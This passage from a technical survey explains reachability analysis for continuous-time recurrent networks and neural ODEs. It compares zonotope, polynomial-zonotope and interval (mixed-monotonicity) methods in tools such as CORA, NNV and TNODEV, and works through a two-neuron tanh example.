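A bias only shifts the point at which the tool evaluates tanh″. In a neural ODE with several layers, an activation function takes a weighted sum of the states as input, so every pair of states can contribute a term. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

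In the two-neuron network, each neuron has one incoming weight of size 2, so the bound is max|tanh″| · r². The table compares this bound with the largest actual difference between the network and its linearisation at the origin, 2(r − tanh r).

| Half-width r | Largest curvature | Remainder bound | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| 0.25 | 0.460 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
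| 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.18 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.770 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

For narrow sets the bound is three times too large, because the formula applies the maximum curvature everywhere, although the curvature is zero at the origin and reaches its maximum only at the edge. Using the tangent also loosens the bound. Between −0.11 and 0.11 the remainder bound is 0.0026, more than ten times the 0.00023 that two well-chosen parallel lines achieve. But choosing those lines requires knowing the shape of tanh, while the Lagrange remainder works for any right-hand side with second derivatives.

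The tool advances the starting square by a step of h = 0.1. It linearises at the origin because that point is a resting state and the centre of the set. The matrix e^(Ah) rotates the plane by 0.2 radians and scales it by 0.905, so the generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) become (0.0887, 0.0180) and (−0.0180, 0.0887).

We guess a remainder of 0.003 for each neuron. The linear motion takes each coordinate to at most 0.107 during the step, the curving of the trajectories adds less than 0.001, and the guessed remainder adds 0.0003. All states therefore stay within 0.108 of zero, where the remainder is at most 0.0025. This is below the guessed 0.003, so the guess is valid. Using 0.0025 instead gives an error of ±0.00026 per neuron at the end of the step. The Taylor model with powers of t up to 2 had an error of ±0.00044, mostly because it dropped the terms of the motion beyond the quadratic, whereas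 the matrix exponential includes the rotation and the decay in full.

### Keeping the generators few

The error adds two generators, (0.00026, 0) and (0, 0.00026), which rotate and shrink with the rest of the set in later steps. After ten steps the zonotope has 22 generators and an axis-aligned half-width of just under 0.050, about 2 per cent more than the true set's 0.049.

CORA users limit the number of generators by setting a maximum order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. At order 20, a zonotope for the two-neuron network can have up to 40 generators, enough for 19 steps. Beyond that, the default reduction method keeps the generators that matter most and encloses the rest in an axis-aligned box, so wrapping affects only the part of the set that the box encloses.

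Even frequent reduction does limited damage in this example. If the tool boxed all the error generators after every step, each step would widen the old error by 6.7 per cent, although the flow shrinks it by 9.5 per cent. By t = 1, the first step's error would have grown to just under twice its original size. The same kind of error grew about 25-fold when a Taylor model carried it as an interval.

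### Bounded inputs

An external input I(t) is an additive term in a CTRNN's equation, just like L(t), so the tool adds their bounds and proceeds as before. The input can vary in any way within its bounds, and because it appears outside the activation functions, it adds nothing to the second derivatives. The main calculation is then the one for linear systems with bounded inputs. An earlier paper, *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs* by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, reports that this calculation took a few seconds for systems with up to 100 dimensions.

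If both neurons of the two-neuron network receive inputs of up to ±0.01, the largest long-run effect on either neuron in the linearised system is 0.01 times the integral of e^(−t)(|cos 2t| + |sin 2t|) over t ≥ 0. The integral is 1.27, so the state eventually stays within about 0.013 of the origin, where the nonlinear terms are negligible. The box from the decay term alone would have half-width 2.01.

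An input that is unknown but constant has a much smaller effect, since it only moves the resting state, by at most 0.006 in each coordinate. This difference matters when comparing tools. The 2026 comparison by Geretti and colleagues includes a ten-dimensional model of a car that follows a planned path despite disturbances and measurement errors. CORA verified it by conservative linearisation in 152 seconds and JuliaReach in 32. But JuliaReach does not support time-varying disturbances, and its developers modelled them as unknown constants, so its result covers fewer situations.

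### Wide sets and splitting

The remainder grows at least with the square of the set's width, which can start a feedback loop in which a wider set enlarges the remainder and the larger remainder widens the set. In the two-neuron network, a remainder of constant size L eventually adds 1.27L to the half-width w, by the same integral as for the inputs. If w is above 0.66, L is 0.77w², so the remainder adds 0.98w². The loop starts once w exceeds about 1.02, because the remainder then adds more than w.

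A starting square with half-width 1 crosses that line almost immediately, because the rotation alone pushes its corners out to 1.08. The enclosure roughly doubles in width by t = 1 and keeps growing, although the true set shrinks.

Splitting the square avoids the problem. Halving both sides gives four squares with half-width 0.5, each with its own linearisation point. Their remainders are at most 0.19, a quarter of the original 0.77, and all four start well below the critical width. However, halving every side produces 2ⁿ pieces for n neurons, which is 32 for 5 neurons and 4,096 for 12. A second round of halving squares these numbers. Reducing the remainder to 0.002 everywhere in the large square would take equal pieces with a half-width of about 0.05, or 20 per axis and 400 in total. The same subdivision in five dimensions gives 3.2 million pieces.

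The 2008 method splits only one generator at a time. It tries each generator, computes the remainders of the two halves relative to the permitted remainder, and keeps the split with the best result. If the halves are still too wide, it splits them again. This works well if one direction causes most of the remainder. In a densely connected network, the remainder is a sum over all neurons, and halving the range of one neuron reduces only that neuron's term. With 12 equal terms, a single split lowers the total by about 6 per cent.

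Another problem is that the two halves of a split zonotope overlap. The overlap is the original zonotope without the split generator. In the example, the overlap after the first step is a thin strip because there are only two long generators. With 40 generators of similar length, it would be nearly the whole set, and the split would achieve very little. Althoff and colleagues recommend reducing the number of generators before a split, which makes the set slightly larger but the overlap smaller.

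Their tool could also delete pieces that earlier pieces already covered. They tried this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system with a limit cycle. The computation took 76 seconds, and after one cycle the reachable set lay inside the set it had started from. Every later cycle must therefore stay within the same reachtube, so a finite-time computation gave a guarantee for all time. The same argument would work for a CTRNN with a limit cycle.

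The method can handle more dimensions if the set doesn't need splitting. On a chain of water tanks, the 2008 implementation took 18 seconds for 6 tanks and 704 seconds for 30, so the time grew somewhat faster than the square of the dimension. But the tanks are an easy case, because the flow into each one depends on only one other tank. A fully connected CTRNN with 30 neurons has up to 900 nonzero second derivatives.

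### Polynomial zonotopes

Instead of splitting the set, a tool can keep more terms of the Taylor expansion. Suppose neuron 2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and let δ = u₂ − 0.5. Its influence on neuron 1 is

−2 tanh(u₂) = −0.924 − 1.573δ + 0.727δ² + e, with |e| ≤ 0.0003.

Linearisation puts the quadratic term into the remainder, for which the Lagrange bound is 0.0076. A zonotope method can do a little better by replacing 0.727δ², which always lies between 0 and 0.0073, with 0.0036 ± 0.0036, but it then treats this term as independent of δ. In a polynomial zonotope, δ² is the square of the same coefficient that describes δ, so the only remaining unknown is e, which is about 25 times smaller than the Lagrange bound.

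Althoff and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call conservative polynomialisation, for strongly nonlinear systems, whose reachable sets are usually curved. Most of the computation is in the products. Squaring a set with 40 generators produces 820 pairwise products, and cubic terms produce many more, so CORA lets the user reduce the set before it computes the error terms.

The quadratic terms of tanh vanish at the origin, so an expansion there with a cubic remainder needs no curved sets. At half-width 0.1 its error bound is 0.0007, compared with 0.0020 for a quadratic remainder. At half-width 1 the bounds are 0.67 and 0.77, so the extra order hardly helps.

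The 2026 comparison shows how CORA's developers choose between the two methods. One problem is a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, whose reachable states the tools had to enclose over 20 units of time. For starting sets with half-widths 0.01 and 0.05, the developers used linearisation, which took 9.3 and 17 seconds. For half-width 0.1 they switched to polynomialisation, which took 248 seconds.

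Polynomialisation sometimes still requires splitting. Geretti and colleagues report that CORA needed 13 starting subsets for another problem, two coupled Van der Pol oscillators whose coupling strength is an unknown constant between 1 and 3. The developers also had to place two artificial surfaces across the flow, on which the tool could shrink the set, to keep the error from growing uncontrollably. CORA took 571 seconds, while JuliaReach's Taylor models took 0.4.

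### Automatic settings

The user of the basic method must choose the step size, the expansion order, the number of terms in the matrix exponential and the maximum zonotope order, and these choices interact. For example, shorter steps reduce the remainder within each step but add generators more often, which makes reductions more frequent. CORA has adaptive versions of linearisation and polynomialisation that adjust all of these settings during the calculation, so the user only has to choose between the two methods.

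The adaptive versions handled all three starting sets in the enzyme problem, but they are not always fully automatic. For a chemical reaction in which some processes run far faster than others, CORA's developers set one precision parameter by hand to reach the required width.

### NNVODE's experiments

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built NNVODE for networks in which one or more neural ODEs alternate with ordinary layers. For the ordinary layers, and for neural ODEs with linear dynamics, the tool uses star sets. These resemble zonotopes, but their coefficients must satisfy linear inequalities instead of each lying between −1 and 1. For nonlinear neural ODEs, it offers four variants of CORA's methods, which use either zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, each with fixed or adaptive settings.

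They compared the four variants on neural ODE models of a damped oscillator, first with two states and then with one or two additional dimensions. Each calculation had a time limit of two hours.

| Added dimensions | Zonotope, fixed | Zonotope, adaptive | Polynomial, fixed | Polynomial, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 s | 574.5 s | 201.7 s | 654.0 s |
| 1 | 146.4 s | 4,205.0 s | 1,573.9 s | 3,440.9 s |
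| 2 | 441.0 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets, but the differences are visible in the plots only under strong magnification. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore used fixed zonotopes for all their later experiments with nonlinear neural ODEs.

The differences may be small because the oscillator models have linear dynamics. In the list of architectures, every layer of the oscillator's neural ODE is labelled only "fc" (fully connected). Elsewhere in the list, "fc" alone marks the linear version of a model and "tanh" the nonlinear one. If the list is correct, the oscillator models' Lagrange remainder is zero and polynomial zonotopes have no curvature to capture. The experiment would then measure how much time the more elaborate methods waste on an easy problem, and would not be evidence against using them on tanh networks with wide starting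 sets.

A second test does use tanh throughout, with six randomly generated networks of increasing size and three sizes of input set. Each network has two neural ODEs in sequence. All times are in seconds.

| Network | States per neural ODE | Input ±0.01 | Input ±0.02 | Input ±0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 2 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| S | 3 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| M | 4 | 59.3 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| L | 4 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 72.9 |
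| XL | 5 | 168.3 | 262.4 | 1,226.3 |
| XXL | 5 | 223.9 | 115.4 | 243.6 |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of states matters most and that additional inputs and outputs matter much less. They point out two exceptions, the first XS run and the last XL run. The XS figure may include one-off preparation, since the two runs with wider inputs took only about 3 seconds. The XL figure is harder to dismiss, because XL took five times as long as XXL with the widest inputs even though their neural ODEs are the same size. The test used only one random network of each size, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the particular weights. The results also include only times, not how tight the sets were.

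The third experiment tests adaptive cruise control, where a neural network controls a car's acceleration to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The researchers used the same controller with three models of the cars' motion: the original equations, a linear neural ODE trained on simulation data, and a nonlinear one using tanh. They proved all three versions safe, taking 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with the linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds with the nonlinear one.

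The linear model was fast because its layers multiply out to a single matrix, which leaves a linear differential equation with no remainder. It also had the largest reachable set of the three. The method is very accurate for linear dynamics, so the extra width probably comes from the trained model itself. A safety proof for either trained model applies to the original cars only with a bound on the difference between the model and the original equations. For this system, replacing the known equations with a tanh network made verification 67 times slower and gave a larger reachable set.

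### Current versions

NNV still relies on CORA for nonlinear neural ODEs. NNV's tutorial *Neural ODEs* analyzes the five-state fixed-point attractor benchmark over 10 units of time, using plain linearisation with steps of 0.05 and zonotopes of order at most 20. The starting set has half-width 0.01, so the remainder at the start is at most 0.00004 times the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights, and the set doesn't need splitting. NNV confusingly calls this method "ode45", which is also the name of MATLAB's ordinary solver, which gives no guarantees. For linear neural ODEs, NNV has a direct method based on the matrix exponential and an approximate one for very large systems.

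The current release of CORA, v2026, came out in October 2025. The main additions that CORA (2025) lists are automatic identification of models from data and better verification of feed-forward and graph neural networks. To analyse a CTRNN, the user supplies its right-hand side as a function, as for any nonlinear system, and chooses one of the methods above. Splitting is off by default and starts only if the user sets a limit on the remainder or repeated enlargements of the guess fail. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) lists four participants in the 2026 comparison of tools for neural-network controllers, including CORA but not NNV.

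CORA (2024) describes the previous release, which added a new algorithm for inner approximations of nonlinear systems. An inner approximation contains only states the system can reach, so if it overlaps the unsafe set U, the network is certainly unsafe.

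## Interval methods

An interval method always encloses the reachable set in a box, which is often much larger than necessary. But the method requires very little computation, because one simulation of a system with 2n variables encloses every trajectory of a network with n neurons.

### A differential equation for the bounds

The method relies on mixed monotonicity, which means that the right-hand side of the equation splits into an increasing and a decreasing part. Coogan (2020), in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, calls the system x′ = F(x) mixed monotone if there is a function d(x, y), the decomposition function, with these properties:

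- d(x, x) = F(x) for every state x.
- dᵢ(x, y) never decreases when a component of x other than xᵢ increases.
- dᵢ(x, y) never increases when any component of y increases.

The embedding system is l′ = d(l, h) and h′ = d(h, l). If l and h start at the lower and upper corners of X₀, the box between l(t) and h(t) contains R(t) at every later time.

For a CTRNN the signs of the weights determine d. The upper bound of neuron i obeys

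hᵢ′ = −hᵢ/τᵢ + wᵢᵢ f(hᵢ + θᵢ) + Σ₊ wᵢⱼ f(hⱼ + θⱼ) + Σ₋ wᵢⱼ f(lⱼ + θⱼ) + max Iᵢ,

where Σ₊ runs over the other neurons with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. An excitatory neighbour thus enters at its upper bound and an inhibitory one at its lower bound, because that combination pushes neuron i up the most. The equation for lᵢ has l and h swapped and uses the smallest input.

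The decay term and the self-connection wᵢᵢ use hᵢ whatever their sign. When a trajectory inside the box touches the upper face for neuron i, uᵢ equals hᵢ, so the neuron's own state is known exactly. All other neurons are within their bounds, so uᵢ rises no faster than hᵢ and the trajectory cannot cross the face. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) points out that an earlier definition needlessly imposed the sign condition on a neuron's own state as well.

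These equations use tanh itself, not a linear or polynomial substitute. They are also the best possible for a box. Coogan cites a theorem that every such system has a tightest decomposition function, which for the upper bound is the largest value of Fᵢ on the face where xᵢ = hᵢ. Finding this value can require an optimisation at every point, or a formula whose number of cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. In a CTRNN, each weighted activation depends monotonically on one neuron, so the formula above already gives the largest value, and all the looseness comes from wrapping. The formula also works for the sigmoid and ReLU, because f only has to be Lipschitz and nondecreasing.

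### The two-neuron network in a box

The starting square is symmetric about the origin, and so is every later box. Both neurons then have the same half-width r, and the four embedding equations reduce to one:

r′ = −r + 2 tanh(r),  r(0) = 0.1.

| Time | Half-width from the embedding | Half-width of the true bounding box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 0.0009 |
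| limit | 1.915 | 0 |

At first r grows like e^t, because the rotation widens a continuously re-boxed set like e^(2t) and the decay shrinks it like e^(−t), as described in earlier sections. If the decay term in the upper bound used the lower bound instead, the box would grow like e^(3t) at first.

The half-width r stops growing at 1.915, where r = 2 tanh(r). Coogan proves that such a resting state of the embedding gives an invariant box, which no trajectory can leave. The embedding also converges to this box from any larger symmetric box, so every trajectory of the two-neuron network ends up in it or arbitrarily close to it. A single simulation therefore gives a guarantee for all time, but the bound is barely tighter than the half-width of 2 that the decay term gives without any simulation.

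Coogan gives a similar example with two variables, one inhibiting and one exciting the other, and a disturbance between −2 and 2. The embedding gives an attracting box with half-widths 1.37 and 1.95. A persistent disturbance makes some such region unavoidable, but the two-neuron network has no disturbance and all its trajectories converge to a point. If the network's weights had size w instead of 2, the equation would be r′ = −r + w tanh(r), and the box would shrink to the origin for w ≤ 1. The interval method can therefore prove convergence when coupling is weak enough for decay to outweigh the widening from rotation.

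### When two simulations give the exact box

If neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight +2 instead of inhibiting it, the equation for r and all the bounds in the table stay the same, but the bounds are exact for this network. The trajectory from the corner (0.1, 0.1) reaches (0.64, 0.64) at t = 2 and then approaches (1.915, 1.915).

If all connections between different neurons have non-negative weights, the upper bounds depend only on upper bounds and the lower bounds only on lower bounds. The embedding then splits into two copies of the network, one started at the lower corner of X₀ and the other at the upper corner. Without uncertain inputs, the network reaches both corners of the resulting box, so no smaller box could contain R(t). *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* (2022) calls such corner trajectories "bracketing systems". Two simulations are also enough if the neurons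 fall into two groups, with only excitation inside each group and only inhibition between them. The simulations then start at the two corners where one group is at its upper bounds and the other at its lower bounds.

Even an exact box can describe the reachable set poorly. In the excitatory version of the example, the corner (0.1, −0.1) moves to within 0.0004 of the origin by t = 2. The reachable set is then a thin strip along the diagonal of a box with half-width 0.64, and almost all of the box contains no reachable states.

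### Choosing better axes

A change of coordinates can make the box fit the strip closely. For the excitatory network, the sum and difference of the two states are suitable axes, because near the origin the sum grows at rate 1 and the difference shrinks at rate 3.

For the original network, no fixed pair of axes stops the embedding from growing. The Jacobian at the origin has trace −2 and determinant 5 in every coordinate system, which together imply that the embedding's growth rate is always at least 1. The axes have to turn with the flow, as they do when a Taylor-model tool uses preconditioning.

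Let v be the state measured on axes that turn anticlockwise at 2 radians per unit of time. The rotation then drops out of the equation, which becomes v′ = −v plus a small term for the difference between tanh(x) and x. If the box in these coordinates has half-width ρ, the extra term is at most 8ρ³/3, so

ρ′ ≤ −ρ + 8ρ³/3.

ρ starts at 0.1 and is at most 0.0372 at t = 1. The axis-aligned box around the rotated square then has half-width 0.049, which matches that of the true set to three decimals.

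This success depends on already knowing the flow well. A large network has many rotations at different speeds, and in a strongly nonlinear network the speeds vary with the state. The new coordinates also mix the neurons, so an activation function takes a combination of several coordinates as its input, and the signs of the weights are no longer enough to construct d.

### Hidden layers

In a neural ODE with a hidden layer, such as u′ = W₂ tanh(W₁u + b₁) + b₂, uⱼ can increase the rate of change of uᵢ through one hidden neuron and decrease it through another. The balance between these effects can change as the state moves, so neither the upper nor the lower bound of uⱼ always gives the largest rate for uᵢ.

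Coogan's tutorial describes a general construction that uses bounds on the Jacobian. Suppose that ∂Fᵢ/∂uⱼ lies between a and b, with a < 0 < b. In the equation for hᵢ, one can evaluate Fᵢ at uⱼ = hⱼ and add |a|(hⱼ − lⱼ) to account for any decrease in Fᵢ as uⱼ increases, or evaluate it at uⱼ = lⱼ and add b(hⱼ − lⱼ). The option with the smaller added term is usually better.

The added terms can be much larger than the uncertainty they cover. One of Coogan's examples contains the equation x₁′ = x₂² + 2. If x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the true range of x₁′ is 2 to 2.25. Slope bounds of ±1, which are exact for this interval, give a range of 1.25 to 3.25. Slope bounds of ±10, which cover all x₂ between −5 and 5, give a range of −7.75 to 12.25. The construction therefore needs Jacobian bounds for a region not much larger than the reachtube, but the reachtube is not known when the calculation starts.

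*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies the same idea to feed-forward networks. The method handles any Lipschitz activation function if the user supplies the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest. It analyzes every partial network inside the main one and intersects the results.

A network verifier can also bound the right-hand side directly. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses CROWN, which encloses the whole network between linear functions of its input. The paper turns these functions into an inclusion function, a pair of formulas that bound the network's output on any given box, and inserts it into the embedding. In the paper's systems, the network is the controller, but the same construction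 applies when the network is the entire right-hand side.

The method has three versions. The global version bounds the network over the whole box. The local version runs CROWN separately on the relevant face of the box for each of the n states, so it takes n calls per integration step instead of one. The hybrid version runs CROWN once on the whole box but evaluates the resulting linear functions only on the relevant face. For ReLU networks, the local version provably gives the smallest box and the global version the largest. The computation for one CROWN call grows with k²N³ for k layers of N neurons, so the local version's n calls add significant computation.

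If the rest of the system is linear, it is better to add its matrix to CROWN's before separating positive from negative entries. Suppose one state influences another with strength 3 directly and −2.9 through the network. Bounding the two influences separately widens the box as if their combined strength were 5.9, although the net influence is only 0.1.

All these versions still produce boxes and are subject to wrapping. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) instead combines CROWN with linear Taylor models. The method forces the upper and lower linear functions to have the same slopes, so the network's output becomes one linear function of the starting state plus an interval, which preserves the relation between the neurons. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) addresses the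 problem by training networks to be mixed monotone.

### Neural ODEs in TIRA

Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *TIRA*, present a MATLAB library with four interval methods and state that its strengths are simplicity and scalability, not accuracy. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, used it to apply the Jacobian-based embedding to neural ODEs. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, a verification tool built on that work, describe the calculation in three steps:

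1. Compute an enclosure of the reachtube with another tool, in their case CORA, and bound the Jacobian over it by interval arithmetic.
2. Construct the decomposition function from these bounds.
3. Solve the 2n-dimensional embedding system once with a numerical solver.

The fast method starts from a reachtube computed by a slower one. Sayed and colleagues count one Jacobian calculation, one construction of d and one integration per call, which leaves out the work of computing the reachtube. A CTRNN doesn't need the reachtube, because the signs of its weights determine the signs of the off-diagonal Jacobian entries everywhere. A neural ODE with hidden tanh layers could instead use the tanh slope bounds 0 and 1, which are valid for every input but usually much looser than bounds computed from a reachtube.

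The 2025 paper reports tests of several variants on two networks: a spiral with two states and ten hidden tanh neurons, and the fixed-point attractor benchmark. The single-step variant solves the embedding once over the whole time horizon, the incremental variant uses each computed box as the starting set for the next step, and the boundary variant starts only from the faces of the starting box. Each also has a sampled-data version, which bounds how the final state depends on the starting state.

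The table gives the paper's tightness score (lower is better) and the running time. The attractor score is for the first two states.

| Variant | Spiral, score | Spiral, time | Attractor, score | Attractor, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, single-step | 24.59 | 0.66 s | 2.29 | 0.83 s |
| Embedding, incremental | 24.59 | 63.13 s | 2.29 | 25.41 s |
| Embedding, boundary | 12.05 | 2.84 s | 2.29 | 7.06 s |
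| Sampled-data, single-step | 12.14 | 0.95 s | 33.57 | 1.34 s |
| Sampled-data, incremental | 23.24 | 111.16 s | 18.92 | 48.06 s |
| Sampled-data, boundary | 12.14 | 4.35 s | 33.57 | 12.76 s |

The incremental embedding took 31 to 96 times as long as the single-step one and did not improve the result. In theory, this is expected if the decomposition function stays the same, because restarting a differential equation from its current state continues the same solution. New Jacobian bounds for each step could tighten the result for the spiral, but not for the attractor, where only the signs matter.

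The sampled-data version uses the sensitivity matrix, which contains the derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. For the two-neuron network at t = 1, its rows are about (−0.15, −0.33) and (0.33, −0.15), and the entries vary by less than 0.02 across the starting square, so their signs are fixed. For example, u₁ at t = 1 is largest when the trajectory starts at (−0.1, −0.1). Simulations from the four corners therefore give the exact bounding box, with a half-width of 0.049, compared with 0.27 from the embedding.

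Bounds on the sensitivity matrix are hard to prove. The matrix has its own differential equation, whose coefficients are uncertain because the Jacobian varies over the reachtube. Loose sensitivity bounds probably explain the poor result on the attractor, where the sampled-data score is 15 times that of the embedding. *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity* (2019) tightens the bounds by sampling the matrix on a grid of starting states and bounding its variation between the grid points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Splitting the calculation into steps reintroduces wrapping because each step starts from a new box. On the spiral, this makes the sampled-data method almost as loose as the embedding.

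Wrapping also caused the embedding to fail on image classifiers that contain a linear neural ODE with 676 or 1,690 states. When every pixel could change slightly, the embedding verified no image within the limits that Sayed and colleagues set for TNODEV. They replaced the embedding with the matrix exponential and boxed the result only once, at the final time. That box is the smallest possible, but its total width was still about seven or eight times that of the box that entered the neural ODE.

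### Propagating only the boundary

The boundary variant relies on the map from X₀ to R(T) being a homeomorphism, which means it is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. This holds because different starting states always lead to different final states and the differential equation can also be solved backwards in time. The flow carries a small ball of starting states around any interior state of X₀ to a region that surrounds its final state. Interior states therefore end in the interior of R(T), and the boundary of R(T) consists of states that started on the boundary of X₀.

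*Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* used this property to verify differential equations. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to neural ODEs and other invertible networks. A longer version, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023), also covers open maps, which send interior points to interior points but need not be one-to-one.

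If the final states from all the faces lie inside a box, so does all of R(T). This argument works only if the safe set has no cavities. Suppose the unsafe set U is a tiny disc around the origin. In the two-neuron network, no trajectory from the edge of the square reaches the origin, so all the trajectories from the edge can be outside U at t = 1, even though the one that starts at the origin stays in U forever. Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that every closed loop in it can shrink to a point. That rules out cavities in the plane but not in three dimensions, where a hollow ball is simply connected. This rarely matters in practice, because the boxes and convex polyhedra that tools usually use have no cavities.

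A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and on each face one neuron has a known starting value. For the two-neuron network, the four embeddings together give a half-width of 0.17 at t = 1, compared with 0.27 from the full square. The gain approaches a factor of two while the box is small, but the growth rate stays the same because a face that starts with zero width in one direction soon widens in that direction too. On the spiral, the boundary variant halved the score but took about four times as long to run.

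Computing bounds from the faces of the initial box gave no improvement on the attractor network, because its first two neurons send no signals to any neuron. The face where neuron 1 starts at its upper bound gives the same upper bound for neuron 1, and the same bounds for all other neurons, as the full calculation. The opposite face gives the lower bound for neuron 1. Together, the boxes from these two faces therefore span the entire single-step box. The same is true for any CTRNN in which some neuron influences no other.

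Boundary propagation helps more when the tool also splits the set. To verify a small two-input network, Liang and colleagues divided the whole input square into 10,000 cells, but dividing only its boundary into 400 pieces was enough. With n neurons and m cells along each axis, the whole box has mⁿ cells and its faces have 2n·mⁿ⁻¹, so using only the faces reduces the count by a factor of m/(2n). With 20 cells per axis, this factor is 5 for two neurons and 2 for five. For twelve neurons it is below 1, so the faces need more pieces than the box.

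To prove that both neurons of the two-neuron network are within 0.1 of zero at t = 2, the interval method must divide the square into 81 equal squares or its boundary into 20 pieces. With the undivided square, it proves only that they are within 0.64. Each additional unit of time requires pieces about 2.7 times narrower to keep the bounds the same width, and therefore about 7.4 times as many squares but only about 2.7 times as many boundary pieces.

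### Choosing which side to split

TNODEV splits the full starting box, one side at a time, and only where the result is inconclusive. Before splitting, it simulates trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points to look for a violation. Sayed and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the side. One picks the longest side, and another picks the side with the largest product of its length and the largest Jacobian entry for that state. The third estimates how the width of the final box changes when the starting box shifts along each axis, which requires n further reachability calculations per split.

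The differences were largest for a twelve-state system in which an eight-neuron CTRNN controls a cart that balances a pole. Splitting the longest side took 2,037 rounds and 2.7 minutes, while the Jacobian rule took 63 rounds and 56 seconds. The rule based on shifts had verified no pieces after 5,000 rounds. Sayed and colleagues recommend the Jacobian rule as the default, although on the nonlinear cruise-control model it took 30 minutes and splitting the longest side took 20.

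### Solver error

The proof that the box contains R(t) applies to the exact solution of the embedding system. TNODEV computes that solution with an ordinary floating-point numerical solver, whose error has no guaranteed bound. Its boxes are therefore not strictly validated, even though its developers call the tool sound. The error is normally tiny compared with the looseness from wrapping. It matters most for networks with non-negative couplings, where the exact solution leaves no margin for it.

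A validated solver would close this gap with a moderate amount of computation, because the embedding starts from a single point and one trajectory is far easier to follow than a whole set. Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto, in *Towards a Set-Based IVP Solver for ODEs on the GPU*, propose a verified interval solver that runs on graphics processors.

A tool could also check the bounds after computing them. The touching argument works for any smooth bounds, provided the upper bounds rise at least as fast as the embedding requires and the lower bounds rise no faster than it requires. The tool could widen the computed bounds slightly and use interval arithmetic to confirm these inequalities over each time step.

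## Bounds from the spread of nearby trajectories

A validated solver can compute a single trajectory with a tiny, guaranteed error bound. If a tool also has a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift from that one, it can enclose them all in a ball around the computed trajectory. Rotation doesn't change a ball's shape, so the turning that widened the boxes of the two-neuron network doesn't widen the ball.

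The ball does start out larger than the box it contains. To contain a box with half-width r in n dimensions, it needs a radius of r√n. For the two-neuron network this radius is 0.141, and the ball has 1.6 times the area of the starting square. With 5 neurons the ball has about 9 times the volume of the box, and with 12 neurons almost 1,000 times.

### The variational equation

Let F(t, x) be the sensitivity matrix of the previous section at time t, for the trajectory that starts at x. Differentiating the network's equation u′ = f(u) with respect to x, and applying the chain rule, gives

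F′ = J(u(t)) F,  F(0) = I,

where J is the Jacobian and u(t) is the trajectory from x. This is the variational equation. It adds n² unknowns to the n states, so a network with 12 neurons has 144 further equations.

The largest singular value of F is the stretching factor, the most by which the flow lengthens a very short line segment that starts at x. Let Λ be an upper bound on this factor over the starting ball. By time t, the flow has carried the straight line from the ball's centre to any other starting state into a curve at most Λ times as long. The distance between the curve's ends is no greater than its length, so a ball with starting radius δ₀ ends up inside a ball of radius Λδ₀ around the centre's trajectory.

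At the origin of the two-neuron network, F(t) is a rotation by 2t radians multiplied by e^(−t). Rotations do not change lengths, so the stretching factor is e^(−t).

### The matrix measure

A cruder bound needs only the Jacobian and no solution of the variational equation. Let y be the difference between two trajectories. Then y′ = J̄y, where J̄ is the average of the Jacobian along the line between them, and

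(‖y‖²)′ = yᵀ(J̄ + J̄ᵀ)y ≤ 2μ‖y‖².

Here μ is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part (J + Jᵀ)/2 over a convex region that contains both trajectories. The distance between them is then at most e^(μt) times the initial distance.

This eigenvalue is the Euclidean case of the matrix measure, also called the logarithmic norm. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) gives the general definition, which works for any norm:

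μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h decreases to 0.

Unlike a Lipschitz constant, μ can be negative, in which case trajectories approach each other. If μ stays below some negative number −c, the system is called contracting with rate c.

In the two-neuron network, tanh has slopes s₁ and s₂ at u₁ and u₂. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has −1 on the diagonal and s₁ − s₂ off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are −1 ± |s₁ − s₂|. Both slopes are greater than 0 and at most 1, so |s₁ − s₂| < 1 and both eigenvalues are negative everywhere. Near the origin, the two connections almost cancel in the symmetric part because they have opposite signs and equal strength.

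Within 0.141 of the origin the slopes differ by at most 0.020, so μ is at most −0.980. The centre of the ball is a resting state and never moves. The ball at t = 2 therefore has a radius of at most 0.141·e^(−1.96), or about 0.020. The choice of norm matters a great deal for this result:

| Bound for the two-neuron network | Growth rate | Size at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
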